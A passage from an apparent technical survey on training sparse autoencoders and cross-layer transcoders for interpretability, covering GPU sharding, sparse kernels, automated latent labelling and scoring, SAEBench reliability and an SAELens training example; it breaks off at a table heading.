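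Larger batches make it easier to split training across GPUs, so Gao and colleagues used 131,072 tokens per batch. They found that batch size had little effect on the final error of SAEs trained to convergence, as long as they adjusted the other settings to match.

### Fully sharded data parallelism

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) also gives each GPU different data, but it divides the weights, gradients and optimiser averages among the GPUs. When the model reaches a layer, each GPU collects the rest of that layer's weights from the others, uses them and then deletes them.

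FSDP works well for a language model with dozens of layers because each GPU needs the full weights of only a small part of the model at any time, and it can fetch the next layer's weights while computing the current one. An SAE has only two large matrices, so gathering one means gathering half the parameters, and the GPUs have little else to compute while they wait. Gao and colleagues therefore considered FSDP inapplicable to SAEs. They also ruled out pipeline parallelism, which places different layers on different GPUs.

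FSDP can still fit a dictionary with a million latents, because one matrix takes up about 15 GB in fp32. With 16 million latents and the same activation width, one matrix would be about 240 GB, three times the memory of an 80 GB GPU.

### Feature sharding

Feature sharding splits the dictionary's latents across GPUs. Each GPU permanently holds the encoder rows and decoder directions for its latents, and all the GPUs process the same batch.

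1. Each GPU computes how active its latents are on every token.
2. It multiplies these values by its decoder directions, which gives its share of the reconstruction.
3. The GPUs add their shares with an all-reduce, so each one has the complete reconstruction.
4. Each GPU calculates the error and updates its own latents.

Each GPU keeps its own share of the weights and their gradients. The all-reduce in step 3 combines $Bd$ numbers for a batch of $B$ tokens and activations of width $d$, while data parallelism has to combine $2md$ gradients for a dictionary of $m$ latents. Feature sharding therefore exchanges less data whenever the batch has fewer than $2m$ tokens, as it nearly always does with a wide dictionary.

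The table compares the schemes for a million latents on eight GPUs, with activations of width 3,584, batches of 4,096 tokens and all numbers in fp32.

| Scheme | Tokens per GPU | Dictionary memory per GPU | Exchanged at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 512 | 120 GB | 30 GB of gradients |
| FSDP | 512 | 15 GB, plus at least 15 GB for the matrix in use | weights and gradients, about 1.5 times the traffic of data parallelism |
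| Feature sharding | 4,096 | 15 GB | 59 MB of partial reconstructions |

With feature sharding, every GPU has to load the whole batch, and none can start the backward pass until the all-reduce is complete. When there are many GPUs, each holds so few latents that waiting for the others can take up much of the step.

TopK adds another exchange, because finding the $k$ largest latents requires comparing values across GPUs. Each GPU has to send its largest candidates to the others. Gao and colleagues limited this traffic by letting each GPU send only about twice its average share of the $k$ latents. With $k = 64$ and eight GPUs, the average share is 8, so each GPU would send 16 candidates. If one GPU held more than 16 of the top 64, the SAE would lose some of them.

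Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent autoencoder on GPT-4 activations by combining data parallelism with feature sharding, splitting the dictionary 512 ways. They needed so many GPUs partly because the encoder's output for a batch of 131,072 tokens contains about 2 trillion numbers, or 4 TB at two bytes each. Divided 512 ways, that is about 8 GB per GPU.

### Sparse kernels

Dividing a dictionary across GPUs doesn't reduce the total computation. Sparse kernels, which are GPU programs that skip inactive latents, do reduce it.

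The decoder needs only the directions of the active latents, but an ordinary matrix multiplication also multiplies every inactive latent's direction by zero. The ordinary multiplication takes about $2md$ operations per token, while a sparse kernel that reads only the $k$ active directions takes about $2kd$. With 64 active latents out of a million, the sparse kernel uses about 16,000 times fewer operations.

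Gao and colleagues count six operations of this size in a training step: the forward passes of the encoder and decoder, and the gradients of the encoder, the decoder, the latents and the bias. With TopK, only the encoder's forward pass has to cover every latent, so sparse kernels can cut the computation up to sixfold. The kernels also save memory. At the largest scales, Gao and colleagues found that a simple implementation could be ten times slower than theirs.

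GPUs read neighbouring numbers in memory much faster than scattered ones, so Gao and colleagues stored the decoder transposed, which keeps each direction's numbers together. Later improvements to these kernels have been smaller. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) merged the error calculation into the decoder kernel, which shortened each step by 5% for a dictionary of 65,536 latents.

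JumpReLU benefits less, at least in principle, from kernels that skip every inactive latent. Its approximate gradient includes contributions from latents just below their thresholds, which these kernels would leave out.

### Switch SAEs

Once the other operations are sparse, the encoder's forward pass takes up most of the computation. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) reduces this computation by dividing the dictionary into $N$ smaller SAEs, called experts, and using only one for each activation.

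A small extra network, the router, gives each expert a probability $p_i(x)$. The activation goes to the expert $E_i$ with the highest probability, and the output is

$$\hat{x} = p_i(x)\,E_i(x - b) + b,$$

where $b$ is a shared bias. Multiplying by $p_i$ gives the router a gradient, so it can learn which expert to choose. An extra loss term encourages the router to send about the same number of activations to every expert. For a fixed total number of latents, the computation falls by a factor of about $N$.

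On GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often matched the reconstruction error of TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the computation. They did worse than TopK SAEs of the same width, because several experts may need the same feature. In the Switch SAEs, 5% to 10% of decoder directions had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with none in the TopK SAEs. Quality dropped slightly on the residual stream and more on attention and MLP outputs.

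Switch SAEs also need less memory for the encoder's output, because only one expert runs on each activation. They don't save memory on the weights, since the GPUs still have to hold every expert. Mudide and colleagues suggested, but did not test, placing each expert on its own GPU so that each activation would need to go to only one GPU.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Redundancy* that, on GPT-2, a Switch SAE did no better than a TopK SAE that used the same computation, even though the Switch SAE had 32 times as many latents. Their result may differ from that of Mudide and colleagues because the two groups tested very different sizes. The TopK SAE in this comparison had only 768 latents, no more than the number of dimensions in the activation, while Mudide and colleagues used 24,576.

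Xu and colleagues' own design uses several experts for each activation and picks the $k$ largest latents across all of them. It also amplifies the differences between the encoder rows within each expert, which makes duplicates less likely. At an L0 between 32 and 128, its reconstruction error was 37% to 43% lower than the next-best design's. Most of the benefit of using several experts came from adding the second.

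Experts are still a promising way to save computation, but the evidence comes almost entirely from a very small model. The larger projects described below use sparse kernels and sharding without experts.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are the hardest dictionaries to fit on GPUs. Researchers replace a model's MLP blocks with a CLT's interpretable latents so that they can trace how the latents affect one another and the model's answer. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

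Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream that the MLP block at layer $\ell$ reads, and $y^\ell$ the block's output. The CLT computes

$$z^\ell = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,z^{\ell'},$$

and training minimises the sum of the squared errors $\|y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell\|^2$ over all layers, along with a sparsity penalty. Each latent reads from one layer but has a separate decoder direction for that layer and every later one.

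These extra directions make CLTs very large. In a model with $L$ layers, the latents of the first layer need $L$ decoder matrices, those of the second need $L - 1$, and those of the last need one. That is $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, plus $L$ encoder matrices. With $m$ latents per layer, the total number of parameters is

$$P = md\left[L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right] = \frac{md\,L(L+3)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of the number of layers.

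Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and activations of width 2,048. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 65,536 latents per layer needs 16 encoder and 136 decoder matrices, each with about 134 million parameters. The total is 20.4 billion parameters, about 16 times as many as the language model has. Separate transcoders for each layer would need only 32 matrices, or 4.3 billion parameters.

The table applies the formula to this CLT and three others. Draye and colleagues trained the first two with their CLT-Forge library. The third is from *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the fourth is an example whose cost Ameisen and colleagues estimated. The last column assumes Adam in fp32 and leaves out activations.

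| Model | Layers | Latents per layer | Matrices | Parameters | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 24,576 | 90 | 1.7 billion | 27 GB |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 65,536 | 152 | 20.4 billion | 326 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32,768 | 702 | 94 billion | 1.5 TB |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | about 119,000 | 945 | about 400 billion | 6.4 TB |

Ameisen and colleagues estimated that the Gemma 2 9B example would take 3,844 H100-hours for 3 billion tokens. They estimated 210 H100-hours for a CLT with 2 million total latents on the 2-billion-parameter version, using 1 billion tokens. Both estimates assume that the GPUs run at half their top speed.

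CLTs also put more load on the network. Under feature sharding, each GPU holds as many parameters as fit in its memory, so it does about the same amount of computation for a CLT as for single-layer transcoders. But the GPUs add up their partial reconstructions at every layer, so they exchange $L$ times as much data. Ameisen and colleagues recommend spending more time optimising the network operations.

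Even so, they found CLTs at least as good as per-layer transcoders for the same training compute. A CLT needs far fewer latents in total to reach the same quality, because one latent can replace several similar ones in different layers.

### CLT-Forge's run on one machine

A GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold the GPT-2 CLT, so data parallelism is enough for it. The Llama CLT needs 326 GB, so data parallelism is impossible on the same hardware. Splitting its latents across eight GPUs puts about 41 GB on each and leaves about half the memory for activations.

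Draye and colleagues found that feature sharding used memory much more efficiently than data parallelism. CLT-Forge also supports FSDP, but they consider it a poor match for CLTs and report that it runs out of memory at larger scales. Another open-source library, *decode clt*, also divides the dictionary by latent.

The Llama run took 17 hours and 35 minutes to train on 307 million tokens, using eight H100 GPUs in one machine. The finished CLT explained about 75% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with an average of 22.5 active latents, apparently per layer. The team trained it in bf16, which they found stable and which needs less memory than the fp32 assumed in the figures above.

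By the counting rule from the first section, this run takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations if every multiplication is dense. Eight H100s at half their top speed could do that in about 2.6 hours. The actual run took almost seven times as long, so it could probably run much faster. Loading the activations and waiting for other GPUs may account for some of the difference.

The same machine trained the GPT-2 CLT on 209 million tokens in just over five hours. The Llama run needed about 18 times as much computation but took only 3.5 times as long. The GPT-2 run used fp32, which is slower, and smaller matrices usually use a GPU less efficiently.

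CLT-Forge can fit a larger Llama CLT on eight GPUs, with 1.5 million latents in total instead of 1 million. To save memory, Draye and colleagues processed only 512 tokens at a time and added up the gradients from four of these groups before each update. They report 27.4 billion parameters for this CLT, but the total is 30.6 billion if you include the decoders that write to a latent's own layer.

### When sparse decoding is faster

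Sparse kernels matter more for CLTs than for SAEs because most of a CLT's parameters are in its decoders. In the Llama example, 136 of the 152 matrices are decoders. Ameisen and colleagues had not used sparse kernels, but estimated that these kernels could reduce the computation by a factor of up to $L/2$.

However, sparse decoding isn't always faster. A GPU performs dense multiplication quickly, while a sparse kernel spends most of its time fetching directions from memory. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers but read only about 3.4 × 10¹² bytes per second from memory. If both methods get equally close to these limits, and the sparse kernel fetches every direction separately, sparse decoding is faster when fewer than about one latent in 300 is active, or about 220 in a layer with 65,536 latents. This is a rough estimate, and the real threshold depends on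 the kernel and the GPU.

During training of a JumpReLU CLT, L0 can fall far enough that sparse decoding becomes faster than dense decoding. CLT-Forge follows Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe, so L0 starts high, and in the GPT-2 run it fell by a factor of about a thousand. CLT-Forge monitors L0 and switches from dense to sparse decoding once L0 falls below a crossover point, as Zhuo and colleagues describe.

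### How Gemma Scope 2 limited the cost

Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders on the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. With dense multiplication, both the computation and the number of parameters would have grown with the square of the number of layers. The team handled the two problems separately.

The team used a variant of Gao and colleagues' sparse kernels. Total computation grew almost linearly with the number of layers, because the number of encoders grew linearly and the sparse decoders added little computation. The number of parameters still grew quadratically, so the team divided the decoder weights among many devices. It used very little data parallelism, because each extra copy of the dictionary would have needed to exchange gradients for all those parameters.

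The team also saved time by starting from single-layer models it had already trained, which are faster to train and easier to run in parallel. It first tried joining latents from different layers into one large dictionary, but many were redundant because a concept that persists through the model has a latent in several layers. The team then developed a way to avoid most of these duplicates.

1. Start with the dictionary for the earliest layer and choose latents from the beginning of its list. The single-layer models use Matryoshka training, which tends to put the most useful latents first.
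2. For each chosen latent, find the most similar latents in later layers by taking the dot product of its decoder direction with their encoder directions.
3. Mark those latents as already covered.
4. Move to the next layer and choose from the latents that are still unmarked.

The combined dictionary then trains as a whole, with L0 gradually reduced as described in the previous section. Google DeepMind tracked the decoder directions during training in a crosscoder, a related model that reconstructs activations at several layers instead of MLP outputs. The directions stayed fairly close to their starting points, which suggests the single-layer latents were already good approximations.

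For the three larger Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind trained only crosscoders and single-layer dictionaries. Each crosscoder covers four layers, so it needs 4 encoder and 10 decoder matrices however deep the model is. A full CLT for the 27-billion-parameter model, which has 62 layers, would need 2,015 matrices. The crosscoders take much less compute to train, but they can't replace every MLP block the way a CLT can.

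### Splitting the decoder by output

Feature sharding still requires the GPUs to add up a full reconstruction for every token. Ameisen and colleagues suggested a way to avoid this in 2025 but had not tried it. Zhuo and colleagues at ByteDance used it in 2026 for their CLT on Qwen3-8B, building on design notes from a report hosted on Neuronpedia by researchers at several organisations.

This scheme still splits the encoder by latent, but each GPU holds a slice of every decoder direction. With eight GPUs and activations of width 4,096, each slice would have 512 numbers. Once a GPU has the indices and values of the active latents, it can reconstruct its slice of the MLP outputs and calculate the error for that slice without adding partial reconstructions from the other GPUs.

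The GPUs therefore exchange active latents instead of reconstructions. A full reconstruction of all 36 layers has about 147,000 numbers per token. This CLT has 360 active latents per token, so sending the position and value of each takes 720 numbers, about 200 times fewer. The backward pass requires another exchange of similar size.

Zhuo and colleagues measured the time per step on 128 GPUs with 8,192 tokens. They tested the new scheme with three decoder kernels that give the same result. The dense kernel fills in zeros for inactive latents. The gather kernel copies the active directions into temporary memory and adds them, while the fused kernel reads and adds them in one operation.

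| Scheme | Computation | Communication | Total per step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder split by latent | 0.800 s | 0.224 s | 1.025 s | 1.0 |
| New split, dense kernel | 0.451 s | 0.101 s | 0.552 s | 1.9 |
| New split, gather kernel | 0.334 s | 0.102 s | 0.436 s | 2.4 |
| New split, fused kernel | 0.281 s | 0.074 s | 0.355 s | 2.9 |

Changing how the decoder was split almost doubled the speed, even without sparse multiplication. The fused kernel then sped up each step by a further factor of 1.6. Communication time fell by 67%, much less than the volume of reconstruction traffic did. Other exchanges between the GPUs probably account for most of the remaining communication time.

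The scheme is easiest to program if the number of active latents is fixed, because every message then has the same size. Zhuo and colleagues therefore used a form of TopK that picks the 360 largest latents across all 36 layers. The usual version would pick 10 in each layer, even though the middle layers are much harder to reconstruct than the last ones. Choosing across all layers lowered the unexplained variance from 27.6% to 27.1% with the same total number of active latents.

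A JumpReLU CLT of the same width did worse, leaving 32.2% unexplained with 452 active latents. But 41% of its latents were dead, and Zhuo and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on the penalty setting, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

Even with the faster scheme, the resources needed for training kept Zhuo and colleagues from trying larger CLTs. In their tests, doubling the number of latents reduced the unexplained variance by only about 11% (for example, from 30% to 27%). Each doubling also doubles the memory for the weights, so the 1.5 TB for Qwen3-8B would become 3 TB.

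## Labelling and testing the learned latents

A newly trained dictionary is a numbered list of unnamed directions. To find out what each latent stands for, teams look at the text that activates it. They automate this work in five steps.

1. Run the model and the dictionary over new text and save the passages that activate each latent most (its top-activating examples).
2. Compute statistics for each latent, such as how often it is active and on which tokens.
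3. Show the examples to a language model and ask it for a short label.
4. Test the label on passages that the labelling model has not seen.
5. Put the examples, statistics and label on a web page that people can search.

### Finding examples for a million latents

A dictionary outputs the active latents for each token, so its output has to be sorted by latent before labelling can begin. The CLT for Llama 3.2 1B in the previous section has about a million latents, so its full output on 10 million tokens is about 10¹³ numbers, or 21 TB at two bytes each. Nearly all of these are zeros, but about 3.6 billion active values still have to be sorted.

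CLT-Forge, the library by Draye and colleagues, avoids the sorting by reading the text only once.

1. Each worker keeps the encoder rows for its share of the latents on a GPU.
2. As the activations stream past, the worker computes how active its latents are and updates a running list of the strongest examples for each one. The list stays on the GPU, and the worker discards everything else.
3. In the same pass, it builds a summary of each latent and, if the user wants labels, a prompt for the labelling model.
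4. It writes the results to its own database, and the library merges the databases at the end. This is faster than writing millions of small files.

The running lists take up little memory. If each latent keeps 20 examples, and each example takes 12 bytes to store its strength and a reference to the passage, a million latents need about 250 MB. Encoding the 10 million tokens would also take little compute, about a minute and a half on one H100 by the counting rule from the first section.

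Writing the labels takes much longer. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, measured about three seconds per label with a 70-billion-parameter model on one GPU. At that speed, a million labels take 36 days, so teams spread the work over many GPUs or pay for a commercial service.

Latents that are rarely active need more text to produce examples for labelling. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text, cut into passages of 256 tokens. About 15% of the latents were never active, so there were no examples to label them from. The inactive share fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, and to 1% with short passages from a data set closer to the training data.

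Anthropic has not released its labelling software. According to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a second language model describes every latent and then predicts its activations from the description. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. According to EleutherAI, the labelling model for the 2023 dictionaries saw 49 examples drawn from different levels of activation.

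### Writing a label

Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to write their labels. For each latent, they showed it 40 passages of 32 tokens, with markers around the active tokens and a note of how strongly each one activated the latent. They estimated the cost at $200 per million latents. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, did not score much higher, and both models' labels scored about as well as a human's. Asking Llama to reason step by step before writing a label took longer and did not significantly improve the labels.

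The choice of examples affects the labels more. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for which "the word stop" is too broad a label and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples tend to be too narrow and fail on passages that activate the latent weakly. Examples drawn from all levels of activation work better on average, though they sometimes produce vague labels. CLT-Forge's running lists contain only the strongest examples, so its labels may well be too narrow. Keeping a random sample of examples for each latent during the same pass would be an easy fix.

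Including passages in the prompt that don't activate the latent can also prevent labels that are too broad. The prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contains ten documents that activate the latent and ten that don't.

### Scoring a label

A good label should let a reader predict when the latent is active, so the usual tests have a second language model make this prediction from the label. The table shows the main methods. The costs are 2024 prices for testing each latent on 100 passages, using Llama 70B for all but the last method. The final column shows how well the scores agreed with human ratings of 81 labels, where 1 would mean that both ranked the labels in the same order.

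| Method | Task | Cost per million latents | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the latent's strength on every token | $36,000 to $187,000 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens are the active ones | about $6,800 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Say whether the passage activates the latent | about $5,900 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Compare the label and passage with a small text-similarity model | about $500 | 0.32 |

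Even detection costs about 30 times as much as writing the labels. A team that only wants an average score for a dictionary can test a sample of 1,000 latents for about $6, but this leaves most of the labels untested.

All four methods assume that a latent responds to something in the text, but some latents are easier to describe by their effect on what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple description. For such latents they proposed intervention scoring, which compares text the model writes normally with text it writes while the latent is artificially changed:

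$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{changed text}) - \log p(\text{label} \mid \text{normal text})\right].$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a scoring model assigns to the label after reading the text. The score is high if the change makes the label easier to guess. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test, so a low score on the usual tests doesn't always mean a latent is meaningless.

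### How repeatable the scores are

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a latent gets the same score when someone repeats the procedure with small changes. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with up to 267 latents in each test. They measured repeatability as

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

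where the first variance is between different latents and the second is between repeated scores for the same latent. They count a value below 0.5 as poor and one above 0.75 as good. Each cell gives the result for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| The random choice of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
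| The labelling model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the steadiest method overall, but even its scores changed a lot when the labelling model was given a different random set of examples. With detection and simulation, the ten best latents from one set overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores hardly changed. Across four text collections, including Wikipedia and computer code, the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did.

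A low ICC can also mean that the latents are all about equally easy to label, so there is little difference between them to measure. Some latents are specific to one kind of text, so their scores should change with the collection of text used. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor repeatability even between two general collections of web text.

A method can agree with people on average and still give unsteady scores for individual latents, so the fuzzing result doesn't necessarily contradict the method's good agreement with human ratings in the previous table. EleutherAI had already noticed that its scoring model failed to spot wrongly marked passages.

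van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with several random sets of examples before comparing dictionaries, and reporting the texts, sampling method and labelling model. This multiplies the cost of scoring, but only for a sample of latents.

### Delphi, Neuronpedia and Circuit-Tracer

Open-source tools cover most of the work after training. Delphi, the library that Paulo and colleagues released with their paper, collects examples, writes labels and scores them. Neuronpedia is a website that shows a latent's label and the passages that activate it. Paulo and colleagues published their labels for several Gemma and Llama dictionaries there, which lets many researchers look up a label without running Delphi.

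Circuit-Tracer shows how latents affect one another on a particular prompt. It works with transcoders, including CLTs, and produces an attribution graph. Each node is an active latent, and each link shows how strongly one latent contributes to another. Labels for the latents make the graph readable. To calculate a link, Circuit-Tracer takes the earlier latent's decoder direction, carries it forward through the model with the nonlinear parts held fixed, and measures how far the result points along the later latent's encoder row.

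Draye and colleagues say that these tools are poorly integrated, so researchers often have to connect several libraries themselves. They also found Neuronpedia's interface useful but hard to extend. CLT-Forge does its own labelling, converts its CLTs for Circuit-Tracer and displays the graphs in a simpler interface written in Python. This helps people who train CLTs with CLT-Forge, but someone with another kind of dictionary may still have to write the connecting code.

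Published labels are best treated as hypotheses. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of AI agents' tool use, used Neuronpedia's descriptions only to cross-check its own labels. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) points to evidence that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script activates a largely different set of latents. A label that names a language may therefore be accurate for only one script.

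### What SAEBench measures

Good labels don't show that one dictionary is better than another. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combined eight tests into a standard suite and used it on more than 200 SAEs of seven types. The times below are for an SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The set-up only has to be done once for all SAEs on the same site.

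| Test | What it checks | Minutes per SAE | Set-up minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | How well the SAE rebuilds activations | 9 | 0 |
| Automated interpretability | Whether labels predict when latents are active | 9 | 0 |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents can identify a known concept | 3 | 15 |
| Absorption | Whether latents for general concepts have gaps | 26 | 33 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender | 6 | 22 |
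| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class leaves other classes alone | 2 | 5 |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city or person without altering others | 45 | 45 |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else | 10 | 33 |
| Total | | 110 | 152 |

The core test also replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstructions and $H_0$ its loss with the activations set to zero, the score is

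$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Absorption is a side effect of training for sparsity. A latent for words starting with S might activate on 95% of them but not on the rest, because a more specific latent for those words also indicates that they start with S. Activating one latent instead of two is sparser, but someone who relies on the general latent will miss the other 5%.

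Results on different tests often disagree. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best alternatives but did much better at separating concepts. Many scores also depend on L0, so Karvonen and colleagues advise training each design at several L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing it with a baseline at each value.

### Which tests can be trusted

In May 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of the suite's scores of overall quality, including sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE. From the spread $s$ of the results, he calculated that two SAEs' single-run scores must differ by about $3.93\,s$ before the difference is probably real. For automated interpretability, this threshold was 0.016, on an average score of 0.839. For one common setting of TPP, it was 0.083,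 almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

Chanin then used artificial data with known features, on which SCR gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. On a real model, SAEs scored lower the longer they trained under some settings of SCR and TPP. He recommends dropping both tests.

Some of the other tests measure only the SAE's encoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions, so that each latent had the wrong one, scores for sparse probing and automated interpretability did not change. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 scored 0.694 for interpretability, compared with 0.790 for the real one, so a fairly high score may be only weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

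Similar designs are the hardest to compare. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each and calculated 34 scores, of which only seven clearly distinguished the variants. Four of these were core measures such as reconstruction error, which can stay the same while the latents change, as Yeung's compression experiments showed. The other three were one RAVEL score and two from sae-probes, which Chanin considers the most reliable test. It uses 113 data sets instead of five, and he suggests expanding the other tests in the same way. The comparison covers only one language model and fairly short training runs, but researchers often compare small variants like these.

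The tests also need maintenance. A newer version of Hugging Face's Transformers library returned a layer's output in a different format, and every RAVEL run failed until Chanin patched the code.

### A dollar to train, a thousand to compare

Training a small SAE costs very little. One earlier estimate is that $1 covers training six SAEs, each with 16,000 latents and a different level of sparsity, on Gemma 2 2B activations from 200 million tokens, including the cost of running the model. This is plausible, since the operation counts used earlier imply that the work takes about half an hour on an H100.

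Comparing designs costs far more. Chanin's March 2026 post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports that he could not show decisively whether several promising changes helped on a real language model. SAEBench's scores were so noisy that he needed several seeds and several values of L0. The results also often conflicted, with TPP rising while SCR fell. He estimated that properly testing one change could easily cost more than $1,000 in computation.

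He gives no breakdown, but run times from his later audit allow a rough estimate of the split between training and testing. Testing each saved version of an SAE took roughly two to three H100-hours. At $2 per hour, that is about $5, or around 30 times the cost of training one of the small SAEs above. Comparing two designs at six sparsity levels with three seeds each requires 36 SAEs. If each trains for 12 hours, as in Chanin's longer runs, training and testing together take just over 500 H100-hours, or about $1,000. In that case training accounts for most of the cost, because a convincing comparison needs many SAEs of a realistic size.

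Researchers can still detect a large improvement with little compute, since it shows up in small SAEs and stands out from the noise. Small improvements are much harder to confirm, though a series of them could add up to a better method. Artificial data allows a quicker first check, because the right answer is known and each SAE trains in 20 to 30 minutes. But it can't replace tests on real models. One change to the encoder raised scores on artificial data but seemed to break SAEs on a language model at the same setting. At a weaker setting, Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise.

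## What shared libraries and released dictionaries provide

Open-source libraries supply code for most of the steps described so far, so a team can train an ordinary SAE without writing its own training loop. Released dictionaries save more work, because a team that finds one for its model doesn't have to train its own.

### A training run in SAELens

SAELens is a widely used library for training and loading SAEs. The main example in Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders* trains a dictionary of 16,384 latents on a one-layer model with 21 million parameters. This version is shorter and groups the settings by purpose:

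```python
cfg = LanguageModelSAERunnerConfig(
    # site and text
    hook_name="blocks.0.hook_mlp_out",
    model_name="tiny-stories-1L-21M",
    streaming=True,
    dataset_path="apollo-research/roneneldan-TinyStories-tokenizer-gpt2",
    context_size=256,
    is_dataset_tokenized=True,

    # dictionary
    sae=StandardTrainingSAEConfig(
        d_sae=16 * 1024,
        d_in=1024,
        l1_coefficient=5,
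        l1_warm_up_steps=1_500,
        normalize_activations="expected_average_only_in",
    ),

    # length and speed of training
    training_tokens=30_000 * 4096,
    train_batch_size_tokens=4096,
    lr=5e-5,
    lr_decay_steps=6_000,

    # shuffle buffer
    n_batches_in_buffer=64,
    store_batch_size_prompts=16,
)
sae = LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner(cfg).run()
```

The last line starts the run, and the library then does the following.

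1. It loads the model and streams the text from Hugging Face, so training can start before the whole data set has arrived.
2. It runs the model on 16 texts of 256 tokens at a time and reads the activations at the chosen site.
3. It keeps 64 batches in a buffer and trains from that. The buffer holds about 262,000 activations, or 1.1 GB. Saving all 123 million activations to disk would take about 500 GB.
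4. It rescales the activations by a constant before they enter the SAE.
5. It trains with the Adam optimiser, raising the L1 penalty over the first 5% of the steps and lowering the learning rate over the last 20%.

Rescaling activations makes it easier to reuse settings across layers and sites. Google DeepMind notes that the length of activation vectors can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so a sparsity penalty that works at one layer could be far too strong or too weak at another.

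Users have to switch on most of these conveniences, but each takes only a line or two. Logging also takes a line or two to switch on, and it sends the reconstruction error, the sparsity and the number of dead latents to a website where the user can follow the run. Checkpoints, which let the user resume an interrupted run, are off in the example. A separate program saves activations to disk so that users can train several SAEs on them.

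The user still has to choose the type of SAE, and copying the example would be a mistake because it trains an L1 SAE. Decode Research labels both L1 and plain TopK SAEs as legacy designs and recommends BatchTopK as a modern design that is easy to train. BatchTopK chooses the active latents across a whole batch, so a token's latents can depend on the other tokens in it. SAELens removes this dependence after training by saving the dictionary as a JumpReLU SAE with fixed thresholds.

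The other designs need more care. The original JumpReLU loss works best with at least 2 billion training tokens, 16 times as many as the example uses. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of SAEBench's eight measures, but these SAEs take longer to train, and the user has to choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries.

No default layer, width, sparsity or learning rate is right for every model. Decode Research suggests starting from the settings of a published SAE, since every SAE trained with SAELens and shared on Hugging Face comes with a file that lists them. It also warns that SAEs often train poorly in bf16, for reasons it doesn't know. Draye and colleagues found bf16 stable for their cross-layer transcoder, so bf16 is worth testing on a short run.

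SAELens is also fairly easy to extend. Decode Research's *Custom SAEs* shows how to register a new design so the standard training program can run it. The library can train on Hugging Face models that TransformerLens doesn't support, and Decode Research's *SAELens* explains how to use a finished dictionary with activations from any PyTorch model.

### Other training libraries

The table compares SAELens with four alternatives. A dash marks a detail that the available descriptions of dictionary_learning and OpenSAE leave out.

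| Library | Designs | Saves activations to disk | Training on several GPUs | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
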